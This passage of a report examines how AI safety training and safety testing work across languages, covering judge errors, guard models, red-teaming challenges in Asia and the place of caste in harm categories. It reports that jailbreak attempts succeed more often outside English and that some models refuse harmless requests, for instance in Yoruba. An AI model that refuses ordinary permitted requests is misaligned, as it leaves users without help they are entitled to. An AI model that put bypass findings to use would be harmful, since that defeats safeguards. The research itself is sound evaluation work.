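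safety cost in language L = share of requests for which the judge prefers the copy without safeguards

A model may write worse Korean than English, but comparing it with an unsafeguarded copy should mostly cancel out that weakness, because both versions share it. Yoon and colleagues then subtract the English result from the Korean one. If the judge preferred the unsafeguarded copy for 55% of requests in English and 65% in Korean, the extra disadvantage for Korean speakers would be 10 percentage points.

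Yoon and colleagues tested Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and found that safeguards generally reduced helpfulness more in these languages than in English. In most cases, the safeguards also reduced harmful answers less, a combination they call a "double penalty". In Chinese, the safeguards reduced harmful answers almost as much as in English but usually reduced helpfulness more. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages only because its safeguards often didn't engage there.

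On the requests closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful, refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness. On the other two sets, the safeguarded models refused hardly more often than the copies, so a test for over-refusal would not detect the loss. Their answers were less helpful mainly because they contained fewer practical steps and covered less.

The copies are an imperfect baseline, since disabling a refusal mechanism isn't the same as never having trained it, and could affect some languages more than others. Yoon and colleagues therefore also compared the two versions on ordinary tasks and repeated the safety training themselves on matched models. With 300 requests per language, a difference of a few percentage points could still be chance. All five languages have at least a moderate amount of data, so the study can't show what speakers of languages with less data,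 such as Hausa, lose from safety training.

### How much English can do

Aziz and colleagues tried a fix that gives a rough idea of how much of the gap a developer could close without data in the target language. They added a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and strengthens the refusal signal if it detects harm, or weakens it if not. They first set up the classifier with examples from high-resource languages only, then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language.

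| Six low-resource languages, three models | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| High-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| With 64 examples from the target language | 67.2% | 12.7% |

The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, so the original gap was 44 points. The high-resource examples closed about a quarter of it (10.6 points), and adding the 64 local examples brought that to just over half (23.3 points). But in Llama, the high-resource examples alone reduced refusals of harmful requests from 32.5% to 24.3%.

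After the repair, better detection would help Gemma much more than Qwen. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still didn't refuse, the classifier had mistaken 94% for harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly detected 68% of the harmful requests that still got through, but strengthening the signal didn't produce a refusal.

Qwen had a more basic problem in Yoruba. Before the repair, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals had little to do with harm. With the local examples, it refused 87.2% of the harmful requests, which would have made it safer for Yoruba speakers, but it also refused 48.6% of the harmless ones. A model like this probably needs more Yoruba in its training as well as a stronger refusal signal.

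All these experiments on models' internals used open models, mostly small ones, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of ChatGPT or Claude. A larger model that understands more languages may need less help. Qwen3.5-27B averaged a harmful-response rate of 0.4% across 59 languages other than English, though that result can't show whether its developer relied on safety data in English or used safety data in many languages. A developer needs at least a few dozen harmful and harmless requests in each language to test whether English safety training has carried over.

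## How translated tests and automated judges miss or invent harm

The developer in the Dodoma example could use a few dozen harmful and harmless requests to check whether its English safety training works in Swahili. But the score will also depend on how well someone translated the requests, how well a judge labelled the answers, and how the developer summed up the labels. A mistake in any of these steps can hide a real harm or create a false report of one.

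### The joint tests led by Singapore

The fullest record of such mistakes comes from a joint exercise by government testing bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced it in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work and ran the tests, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

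The partners tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in five categories of harm. A full set had 699 requests: 251 attempts to get around a model's safeguards, 148 requests about private information, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They translated these from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages got only part of the set, but the partners still produced more than 6,000 newly translated requests.

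A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People then labelled the same answers, and the published safety rates use the human labels where the two disagreed. By those labels, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable on average. The rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Attempts to get around safeguards succeeded most often, especially outside English. In Japanese, they worked on one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

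These rates come from a single run of two models that developers have since replaced. The comparison between the automated judge and the people remains more relevant.

| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The judge did worst in Japanese, which has a lot of digital text, and much better in Swahili, which has far less. A tester therefore can't use the amount of text in a language to guess how far to trust a judge.

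These figures don't measure how often the judge misread harm. In French, the judge and people agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and most of their disagreements were about whether an answer counted as a refusal. In a breakdown of 800 Japanese answers published by Japan's institute, they disagreed about acceptability in 59 cases (7.4%) and about refusal in 159 (19.9%). The 18.9% for Japanese therefore probably consists largely of disagreements about refusal. Even if the judge reads Japanese poorly, that can't explain all the disagreement, because 62% of the answers to the requests taken from AILuminate were in English.

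### Translated requests

The native speakers missed some translation errors. One English request asked for help forging handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, "to copy", which sounds innocent. If a model helps, a judge working from the English wording will record help with forgery, even though the Malay version mentions only copying. If the judge works from the Malay wording, the test no longer measures how the model responds to requests for forgery.

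A bad translation can also cause a false refusal. In another Malay request, the English word "Hello" became "Helo", and the model declined to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word. The Telugu translators worked from English versions of some requests first written in Japanese, so any mistake in the English carried over.

Mistranslation may be fairly rare. Zhang and colleagues found too few bad translations to explain most of the gaps they measured. But an accurate translation can still be unlike anything a native speaker would type. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns of both this "translationese" and shifts in meaning. The joint tests, for example, used requests in formal Farsi, but people may chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is very different.

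A model may not answer in the language of the test, even when the translation is good. One of the two models answered half of the Cantonese requests entirely in English and 42% of them entirely in Mandarin. In Telugu, more than 75% of one model's answers were in English. A Telugu speaker who reads no English can't use such an answer, but it can still count as acceptable. The Telugu annotator also marked many answers harmless only because they were irrelevant to the request, and asked whether giving irrelevant answers might be more dangerous in real use than the "harmless" label suggests.

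### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A judge makes two kinds of mistake, missing harmful answers and flagging safe ones. The rate it reports depends on both:

measured rate = (true rate × share of harmful answers caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of safe answers flagged)

Suppose a model is somewhat more harmful in language L than in English, and the judge reads L less well. The numbers are invented.

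| | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful-response rate | 20% | 25% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 90% | 60% |
| Safe answers the judge flags | 2% | 2% |
| **Measured rate** | 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.02 = **19.6%** | 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.02 = **16.5%** |

The model is more dangerous in language L but gets a better score there. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the judge labels 88.5% of the answers in L correctly even though it misses 40% of the harmful ones. In XSafety, the 2023 test in ten languages, human checkers happened to find that 88.5% of ChatGPT's judgments were correct too.

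A developer that knows both of the judge's error rates in L can correct the score:

true rate = (16.5% − 2%) ÷ (60% − 2%) = 25%.

To learn those error rates, it needs people who read L to label a sample of answers.

The Japanese breakdown shows that a catch rate as low as 60% is realistic.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
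| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |

The human raters agreed with the judge on every answer it flagged as unacceptable, but it caught 51% of the answers they found unacceptable from one model and 37% from the other. Japan's institute calls the judge promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. That seems generous, since a screening tool has to catch most of the bad answers, and this one missed more than half across the two models. The raters could also see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have drawn them towards it. If so, its true catch rate would be even lower.

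In the disputed cases across all languages, the judge had most often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The same mistake was common in English answers about privacy, so it isn't specific to other languages. But if a model adds such warnings more often in Cantonese or Telugu than in English, the judge will miss more harm in those languages.

The human annotators didn't apply the rules consistently either. The Cantonese annotator accepted an answer that gave details on making fake videos of a public figure, because the guidelines allowed such answers if they carried a warning, but called the rule questionable. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Several languages had only one annotator. Part of the difference between Japanese and Cantonese in the table of disagreements may therefore come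 from how strict the annotators were.

### Refusals that the judge didn't recognise

The disputes about refusals affect tests of over-refusal. People counted 152 refusals among Model 1's Japanese answers, while the judge counted 67. For Model 2, people counted 224 and the judge counted 150. The partners observed that models seldom refused bluntly in Japanese, Korean, French or Farsi, where a flat "no" can seem rude. In Farsi, the judge recognised a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer.

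Most of these refusals were presumably right, because most of the requests seem to have been harmful. But a judge with the same weakness would also miss refusals of harmless requests, so a model that kept politely refusing them in Japanese would appear to serve Japanese speakers well. In Swahili, by contrast, the judge counted significantly more refusals than people did, although it also missed one that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). If the judge reported more over-refusal in Swahili than in Japanese, its errors could account for the entire difference.

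### Other checks on judges

Some evidence is more favourable to automated judges. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 both graded one model's answers to MultiJail in ten languages. They labelled 9 and 8 answers unsafe in English, 34 and 49 in Korean, and 129 and 133 in Swahili, out of about 315 in each language. In a separate sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o slightly overcounted harm, labelling 150 unsafe where people labelled 136.

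Two judges can reach the same totals while disagreeing on individual answers, and they may share the same mistakes. These two also disagreed about how many Swahili answers were too garbled to count (94 versus 71). But the gap between 3% in English and 41% in Swahili is too large for ordinary judge error to explain. Judge error matters more for the smaller gaps that many newer studies report, like the five-point gap in the invented example.

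Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had bilingual people check a 5% sample of GPT-4o's labels in their test of twelve South Asian languages. Cohen's kappa was about 0.64. If the people used the four labels in roughly the same proportions as GPT-4o did overall, the two agreed on about 76% of answers. If the other 24% were errors by GPT-4o, independent in each language, even a perfectly consistent model would get twelve correct labels for only

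0.76¹² ≈ 0.04, or 4%

of requests. The agreement rate in the study was 12.8%. The errors surely aren't independent, since a judge that misreads an answer in Hindi may misread a similar one in Marathi, and some of the mistakes will be the human checkers' own. Still, the judge could account for much of the instability that the study attributes to the models.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched papers published by the ACL, the language-technology society, up to November 2025. It found 650 that mentioned automated judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate work in several languages or in low-resource languages. Four of the 33 concerned safety or toxicity. Most of the 33 relied on one judge, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges into a single label.

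### Guard models

A guard model makes the same kind of decision as a judge, but in a live product, where its mistakes affect users. It lets harmful content through if it is too lax and blocks harmless messages if it is too strict. When it blocks a harmless message, the user sees a refusal that the language model did not generate.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, from October 2026, measured both errors in eleven languages. It tested two families of guard model, Qwen3Guard, which its developer says covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard, which was trained for 17, including all eleven in the study. The test items come from two public collections that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmless items resemble hate speech. In one type, for example, a reply quotes an insult to condemn it. The hateful items demean a group without using slurs or swear words. The table shows results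 for five of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

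Both models missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language, but they also flagged the fewest harmless items in Hindi. Counting only wrongly blocked speech would therefore make them appear to treat Hindi speakers best. The Hindi items are in Latin letters, as many people type Hindi online, so a test in the standard script could have missed the problem. PolyGuard flagged more harmless speech in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

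A bigger guard model didn't solve this. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the chance that a hateful item scored higher than a harmless one rose from 0.65 with the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. At its normal setting, the 8B version missed 63.4% of the hateful items in Arabic, while the smallest missed 49.7%. The Arabic and Hindi items were readable, since individual native speakers sorted them into hateful and harmless with accuracies of 0.86 and 0.92, averaged over the two kinds of item.

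The rates of wrongly flagged speech probably overstate what chatbot users experience. The developers built these guard models to screen requests to a chatbot, not to find hate speech, and the harmless items are deliberately tricky. Some labels are disputable because French annotators called 55% of the "harmless" items hateful. The three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and they argue for that approach. These points cast more doubt on the absolute figures than on the contrast between English and Arabic. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the study can't show what happens in Hausa.

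### Averages and worst languages

Even when labels are accurate in every language, an average score can hide a failure in one language, as it did for Vicuna in Bengali. The table shows Yong and colleagues' full comparison of the XSafety results, where a higher score means fewer unsafe answers.

| Model | English | Average | Worst | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
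| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

A buyer who saw only the English scores would put Vicuna second, although it comes last on both the average and the worst score.

The worst score can also be misleading, because a developer could improve it by leaving out a difficult language. Llama 2 seems to beat ChatGPT, 63.5 to 62.6, but it has no results in Arabic or Bengali. In the eight languages where both models have results, ChatGPT's worst score is 79.0.

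Chance also makes the worst language look worse than it is. In simulations for *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. The measured rates for the best and worst languages still differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language, and by 3.3 points with 800. XSafety has 2,800 requests per language, so chance can't explain a drop from 99.0 to 62.6. Many tests are far smaller, and they will always produce a "worst" language even if the model serves every language equally well. The paper recommends reporting the gap that chance alone would produce alongside the gap that the test found.

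### What sound practice requires and what it costs

The Frontier Model Forum wrote its brief for tests of severe risks, but most of its advice applies to any multilingual safety test. The brief advises developers to have native speakers write test requests, to check each judge separately in every language, and to report results by language and type of harm, along with how much human raters disagreed. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product. Otherwise, a developer can't know whether a failure in Arabic comes from the model or from the guard model in front of it, which need different fixes.

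The joint testers have adopted some improvements. For a later exercise on AI agents, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they used two automated judges instead of one and had people record separately whether an answer was comprehensible and in the right language. But those people could still consult the judges' verdicts, and the developer of one judge claims support only for English.

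The main requirement is time from people who read the language well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that, with a normal error rate of 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language that does 10 points worse. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Testers need this many cases for each type of harm they want to compare, and for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The joint tests had only 100 requests for each type of crime.

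A test covering ten languages and five types of harm, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests for each combination, would produce 20,000 answers. If a person needs two minutes for each, reading them all once takes about 670 hours, and having a second person read every answer doubles that. Some of the material is also unpleasant to read.

Checking an automated judge takes more work as models get safer. To estimate what share of harmful answers the judge catches, people first have to find harmful answers. If a quarter of a model's answers are harmful, 200 answers will contain about 50, which is enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within roughly 14 percentage points. If only 2% are harmful, people have to read about 2,500 answers to find 50.

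The Frontier Model Forum accepts that nobody can run full tests in 7,000 languages. It proposes them for a few high-priority languages and a minimum safety check for low-resource ones. That is probably unavoidable, but many languages may get only a basic test scored by an automated judge whose accuracy nobody has checked.

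## Harms missing from English safety categories, and whether this is hermeneutical injustice

The list of harms had no entry for the Dodoma chatbot's referral to a pharmacist the user could not reach, so better translations and judges would not have caught it. To find real cases like this, someone has to ask people in other countries what they would add to the standard lists, as a Singaporean government agency did in nine Asian countries in late 2024.

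### What nine countries would add

The agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), worked with the civil society organisation Humane Intelligence and a partner institute in each country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes how 54 people, mostly experts on culture and language, came to Singapore to test four models for stereotypes in English and in a language of their own country. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models. Another 308 people joined online. Across the in-person and online rounds, participants flagged 5,313 answers as biased, and human annotators accepted 3,222.

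Before the tests, IMDA held two online workshops on successive days. The workshops started from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a common test for stereotypes in the English-speaking United States. The experts gave examples for each category of bias and then voted for the three that mattered most in their country.

| Category of bias | Does BBQ have it? | Countries that put it in their top three |
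|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | 5 |
| Socio-economic status | Yes | 5 |
| Region within a country | No | 5 |
| Religion | Yes | 4 |
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | 3 |
| National identity | Yes | 2 |
| Age | Yes | 1 (Vietnam) |
| Physical appearance | Yes | 1 (South Korea) |
| Caste | No | 1 (India) |
| Disability | Yes | 0 |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | 0 |

Prejudice against people from a particular region, which BBQ leaves out, got as many votes as gender. IMDA had put regional prejudice on the workshop's list, but the Indian experts added caste themselves and ranked it first. For the tests, IMDA put caste under "unique challenges", a heading for biases specific to one country.

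Vietnam's entry under the same heading was prejudice against young people, since Vietnamese society gives more respect to the old. BBQ does have a category for age, but a test that covered age only by looking for prejudice against old people would miss prejudice against the young.

A judge who doesn't know the country would miss some of the stereotypes. One participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and told the model to choose suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which matches local stereotypes. One dialogue is weak evidence of a stereotype, though, because a model that assigned these three names to the three crimes at random would produce the same match one time in six.

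Other accepted answers look fairly harmless. When a participant had a model fill in a Chinese city in the question "Are people in [mask] really rich?", it produced "Shanghai", one of China's richest cities. The total of 3,222 therefore shouldn't be read as a count of serious harms.

IMDA also compared how often annotators accepted the flagged answers from the Singapore round.

| Category | English | Regional languages |
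|---|---|---|
| Race, religion and ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Region and national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Socio-economic status | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Unique challenges | 44.3% | 77.3% |

IMDA takes the higher rates outside English as a sign that safeguards are weaker there, but warns of several confounding factors. The rates may also differ because different people graded the answers. IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English ones, while each country had its own annotator for its language. The gap was widest for the "unique challenges", where local knowledge matters most, so some of the IMDA-affiliated staff may have missed biases that a local annotator would have recognised. The local annotators may also have been more lenient about what counted as bias, or the models may have been more biased outside English. Having both groups grade the same answers would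 show which of these explains the gap.

### Global and local harms

IMDA asked which categories people would add, whereas Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) studied single requests in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful requests and label each as global or local. People across the world recognise a global harm as harmful, while recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. Their example of a local harm is a Filipino question asking why the Badjao should not get an education. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out.

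Of the 7,419 requests, 34% were labelled local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The share in English was 42%, so English speakers have many local harms too. The label also depends on what the annotator knows, and a harm may seem global mainly because American culture has made it famous. For example, one request labelled "global" is a Spanish question about suicide that names an American brand of detergent.

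The annotators worked from a fixed list of categories, so the collection can't show that a category is missing. The question about the Badjao is a local example of discrimination, a category most lists already include.

Aakanksha and colleagues then trained a small open model on six of the languages, using global examples, local examples or both. Safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and they used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The original model's figures are calculated from the reductions they report.

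| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to global requests | Harmful answers to local requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 36% | about 26% |
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Training on global harms alone cut harmful answers to local requests by more than half, and adding local examples hardly changed the result. This is good evidence for the view that one shared list of harms is mostly sufficient, because what the model learned about harm extended to cases it hadn't seen. However, training on local examples alone worked best for both global and local requests, which surprised the researchers.

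GPT-4, which judged the answers, may have undercounted harmful ones. In a sample from the model trained on both kinds of example, native speakers rated 30.5% of answers harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4% harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-4 misses local harms more often than global ones. If so, the figures for local requests are too low. In French, harmful answers to local requests became more common after training, even though harmful answers overall became rarer.

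*How I Aligned Your Model* provides newer evidence on the same question. Its researchers replaced details in translated requests with local groups, organisations and events, then tested eight open models on two sets of requests. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, models gave fewer harmful answers to the localised versions than to the translated ones. But some localised requests drew harmful answers when the translated versions did not. A familiar local name may make a harm easier to recognise. The localised set may also be easier, because it includes only requests for which a fitting local detail existed.

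Models don't seem to handle local harms worse in general, but testers still need local requests to find which of these harms a particular model handles badly.

### Antisemitism and war in Persian

In July 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation*, which compared AI models' answers in English and Persian. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 in March, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. They asked each question ten times in each language, worded as if by a user who might have read conspiracy theories. They concluded that every model named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English.

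One question was whether recent American behaviour towards Iran could be described by a Persian adjective that means "Jewlike" and implies bad qualities supposedly typical of Jews. In English, Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope or refused to answer. In Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and military strategy.

One of Gemini's Persian answers mentioned that people often use the word for bad moral qualities, and another warned that religious or ethnic traits are a poor basis for analysing a state's behaviour, so the answers did not present the word as entirely neutral. However, none of the Persian answers that ADL printed called the word antisemitic. ADL printed answers to this question only from Gemini, so the example doesn't show how the other three models answered.

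The study has other weaknesses. ADL gives no rates for how often each model failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker reviewed only 20 of them at random, plus some key ones. The stated total is 800 answers, but the eight questions that ADL says it used would give

8 questions × 10 runs × 4 models × 2 languages = 640.

One of ADL's tables quotes answers to a "Prompt 10", so there were probably ten questions, which would give 800.

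ADL also applied what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, and some of its comparisons depend on that framework. For example, it criticises a Persian answer from Grok which said that Donald Trump was not a puppet of the Jews but that Israel's government strongly influenced him. Readers will disagree about whether the second half of that answer is antisemitic or a claim about foreign policy. The evidence about the slur is more convincing because ADL reports that Persian speakers themselves understand the word as derogatory.

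ADL also found problems that readers can recognize without taking a view on antisemitism. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links to sources, while its Persian answers contained none. Several of one model's Persian answers discussed what America might do if a war broke out, while its English answers described the war already in progress and the American soldiers killed in it. (ADL's summary attributes one of these failures to Gemini, but its table labels the answers as Claude's.) A person in Tehran who asked an ordinary question about the war could have received a dangerously outdated answer.

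An older model, GPT-3.5, showed a similar problem when Kazenwadel and Steinert asked it in 2023 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) reports that the model gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for an attack on alleged Kurdish fighters, and lower ones in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli airstrikes. Two people who asked the same harmless question in different languages would come away with different beliefs about how many people had died.

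### What hermeneutical injustice means

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "hermeneutical injustice" in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job because a professor kept touching her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit and had to explain why she had left, she had no accepted term for what had happened and wrote that it was for personal reasons. The authorities turned her down. Wood and other women later discussed their experiences, found that many of them had similar stories, and named the problem "sexual harassment".

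Fricker's account has three parts:

1. A person has an important experience that she needs to understand or explain to others.
2. The concepts that her society shares don't fit it.
3. They don't fit because people like her have had too little say in forming those concepts.

The third part separates injustice from ignorance. Fricker gives the example of someone with an illness that doctors don't yet understand. This person also struggles to explain what is happening and may suffer a great deal, but Fricker calls this bad luck rather than injustice. In Wood's case, however, men held most of the positions with influence over law, journalism and workplace rules. The professor also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but that didn't put him at any disadvantage.

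Testimonial injustice is a different wrong, which happens when a listener believes someone less because of prejudice against the group she belongs to. Kay and colleagues use the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as an example. Residents had the words to describe the problem, and reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. The authorities didn't believe them and repeatedly dismissed their reports, until researchers found alarmingly high levels of lead.

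In an intermediate case that also matters for safety tests, people may have a good concept for what happens to them and explain it clearly, while those with more power keep using concepts that leave it out. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus named this "willful hermeneutical ignorance" in 2012. To remedy it, those who write the tests need to ask the affected people and act on the answer. If nobody has the concept yet, affected people need the time and opportunity to work it out together, as Wood and the other women did.

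### Applying the idea to languages

Kay and colleagues distinguish four kinds of epistemic injustice that involve generative AI. Two are forms of testimonial injustice, in which a model repeats prejudices from its training data or a user deliberately makes it produce lies that discredit a group. The other two are hermeneutical. In one of these, "generative hermeneutical ignorance", a model erases or misrepresents people's experience because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret it. Their example is a set of AI-generated "historical" selfies in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors all have the same broad American smile. They write that neither developers' safety mechanisms nor the people who rate answers during training detect this kind of misunderstanding.

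The last kind, "hermeneutical access injustice", is their main application to languages. Speakers of languages that developers have neglected receive worse or different information, as with the airstrikes. The unfairness seems real, but the name fits poorly. A Turkish speaker who reads too low a death toll has every concept she needs to understand an airstrike but lacks the correct number. Fricker treats the unfair distribution of information and education as a separate problem from the two injustices she describes. That distinction is useful here because more accurate answers in Turkish would help this reader, but a new category on a list of harms would not.

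Helm and colleagues (2024), as summarised in Khanna and Li's *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), make a claim closer to Fricker's. They argue that language technology has a built-in preference for certain languages, and that it represents the languages of dominant groups precisely but is much less able to represent concepts that matter to marginalised communities. For example, Swahili has separate words for rice in the field, uncooked rice and cooked rice, and a system that treats all three as the English "rice" loses the distinction. If the lost distinction is between two kinds of abuse, a complaint that depends on it will make no sense to someone who reads only the output.

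Khanna and Li apply the idea to cases it does not easily fit. They call it hermeneutical injustice when the isiZulu text used to train a model lacks words for dinosaurs or evolution. This could hold back a Zulu-speaking pupil, but she has no experience of dinosaurs that she is struggling to explain. They also call it testimonial injustice when a system processes Swahili worse than English, because the system in effect treats Swahili speakers as less worth listening to. But Fricker's concept requires a prejudiced listener, and a model can misunderstand Swahili without prejudice if it was trained on too little of it. The person affected may still suffer just as much. Khanna and Li mention asylum seekers whose claims depend on machine translation. A wrong translation could put an asylum seeker's life at risk even if everyone who reads it is willing to believe her.

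Neither application is mainly about safety tests, but the idea extends to such tests. A benchmark's categories are a small shared vocabulary. Developers use them to decide what to measure, and regulators read the results. If a harm has no category, the people who suffer it can't cite a score for it, and a developer can truthfully report that its model passed. Whether this is an injustice in Fricker's sense depends on why the category is absent.

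### Caste, a harm with a name

Caste discrimination is the clearest case of a harm that people named long before the tests existed. India's 1950 constitution forbids it, and the word "caste" is in English dictionaries, but BBQ has no category for it. The concept was therefore available both in India and in English, but test designers didn't adopt it.

Some designers have included caste in their safety tests. *IndicSafe*, a South Asian test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, has nine categories of request, one of which is "Gender & Caste Discrimination". The others include religious hate, political manipulation and health misinformation, which could appear on an English list without changes. The team wrote the original requests in English, so the language didn't prevent them from including caste. Only 45 of the 500 requests fall in the caste category, and they also cover gender, so a developer can't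 use the category's score to determine how its model handles caste alone.

Campaign Asia, a trade publication, reports that models showed caste bias in response to Hindi requests in IMDA's challenge. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri asked whether Brahmins, who rank highest in the traditional hierarchy, are superior to other castes. Their judge labelled the result unsafe in Hindi, but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

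Leaving caste out of BBQ doesn't seem unfair in itself, because the benchmark covers stereotypes in the English-speaking United States and a small team with limited money has to stop somewhere. Limited effort explains why its list of categories is short, but the list includes physical appearance and not caste because it describes that country. The omission becomes a problem when a developer uses BBQ as evidence that a model is free of bias in India.

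Adding the category also took little work. The Indian experts put caste at the top of their list during two days of online workshops. Testing for it takes far more, since IMDA calls human testing and grading very resource-intensive. The next round, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, but it tested for leaks of private data instead of stereotypes. A shortage of money can therefore reasonably explain why caste gets little testing, but it doesn't explain well why caste would be left off a list of harms.

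A designer who has never heard the suggestion to include caste is ignorant in the ordinary sense. Pohlhaus's term, "willful hermeneutical ignorance", fits a developer who sells a chatbot in India, knows about IMDA's and IndicSafe's work, and still reports bias results without caste. The sources don't show that any particular developer has done this, though developers can now find the category, and test requests for it, in English.

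### Who writes a local list

Testers who used only the categories each country proposed would cover some new harms but miss others. A list built only from the votes in IMDA's workshops would have added caste but left out disability and sexual orientation, which BBQ includes. No country ranked either among its top three, and neither became one of the challenge's main categories, although people face discrimination on both grounds in many countries, including some of these nine.

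Each country had only three votes, so this result doesn't mean the experts thought disability unimportant. But a small group can lose every vote in every country and still suffer serious harm. Participants in Indonesia reported that their society links gay people with AIDS and immorality. If the majority decides which harms to test for, it is unlikely to choose those affecting people who face that kind of prejudice.

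For China, the expert participants ranked Western prejudice against Chinese people first, followed by prejudice between regions and gender bias. Race and religion were not in the top three, and the examples that IMDA published for China don't mention the country's ethnic minorities. These omissions could reflect what the participants cared about or what they felt able to say, but we can't tell which from the list.

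Grading rules can introduce the same problem. IMDA advises setting the threshold for a harmful answer by each country's cultural and social expectations. This helps annotators recognise local insults, but in a country where most people look down on a minority, an answer that demeans that minority would meet those expectations.

Law can also shape the choice of harm categories. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri based theirs partly on Indian law's limits on speech, including section 295A of the penal code, which punishes deliberate insults to religious feelings. A test based on that law might catch real incitement against Muslims or Christians. It might also mark criticism of a religion as unsafe, and train models to avoid subjects that people have a right to discuss.

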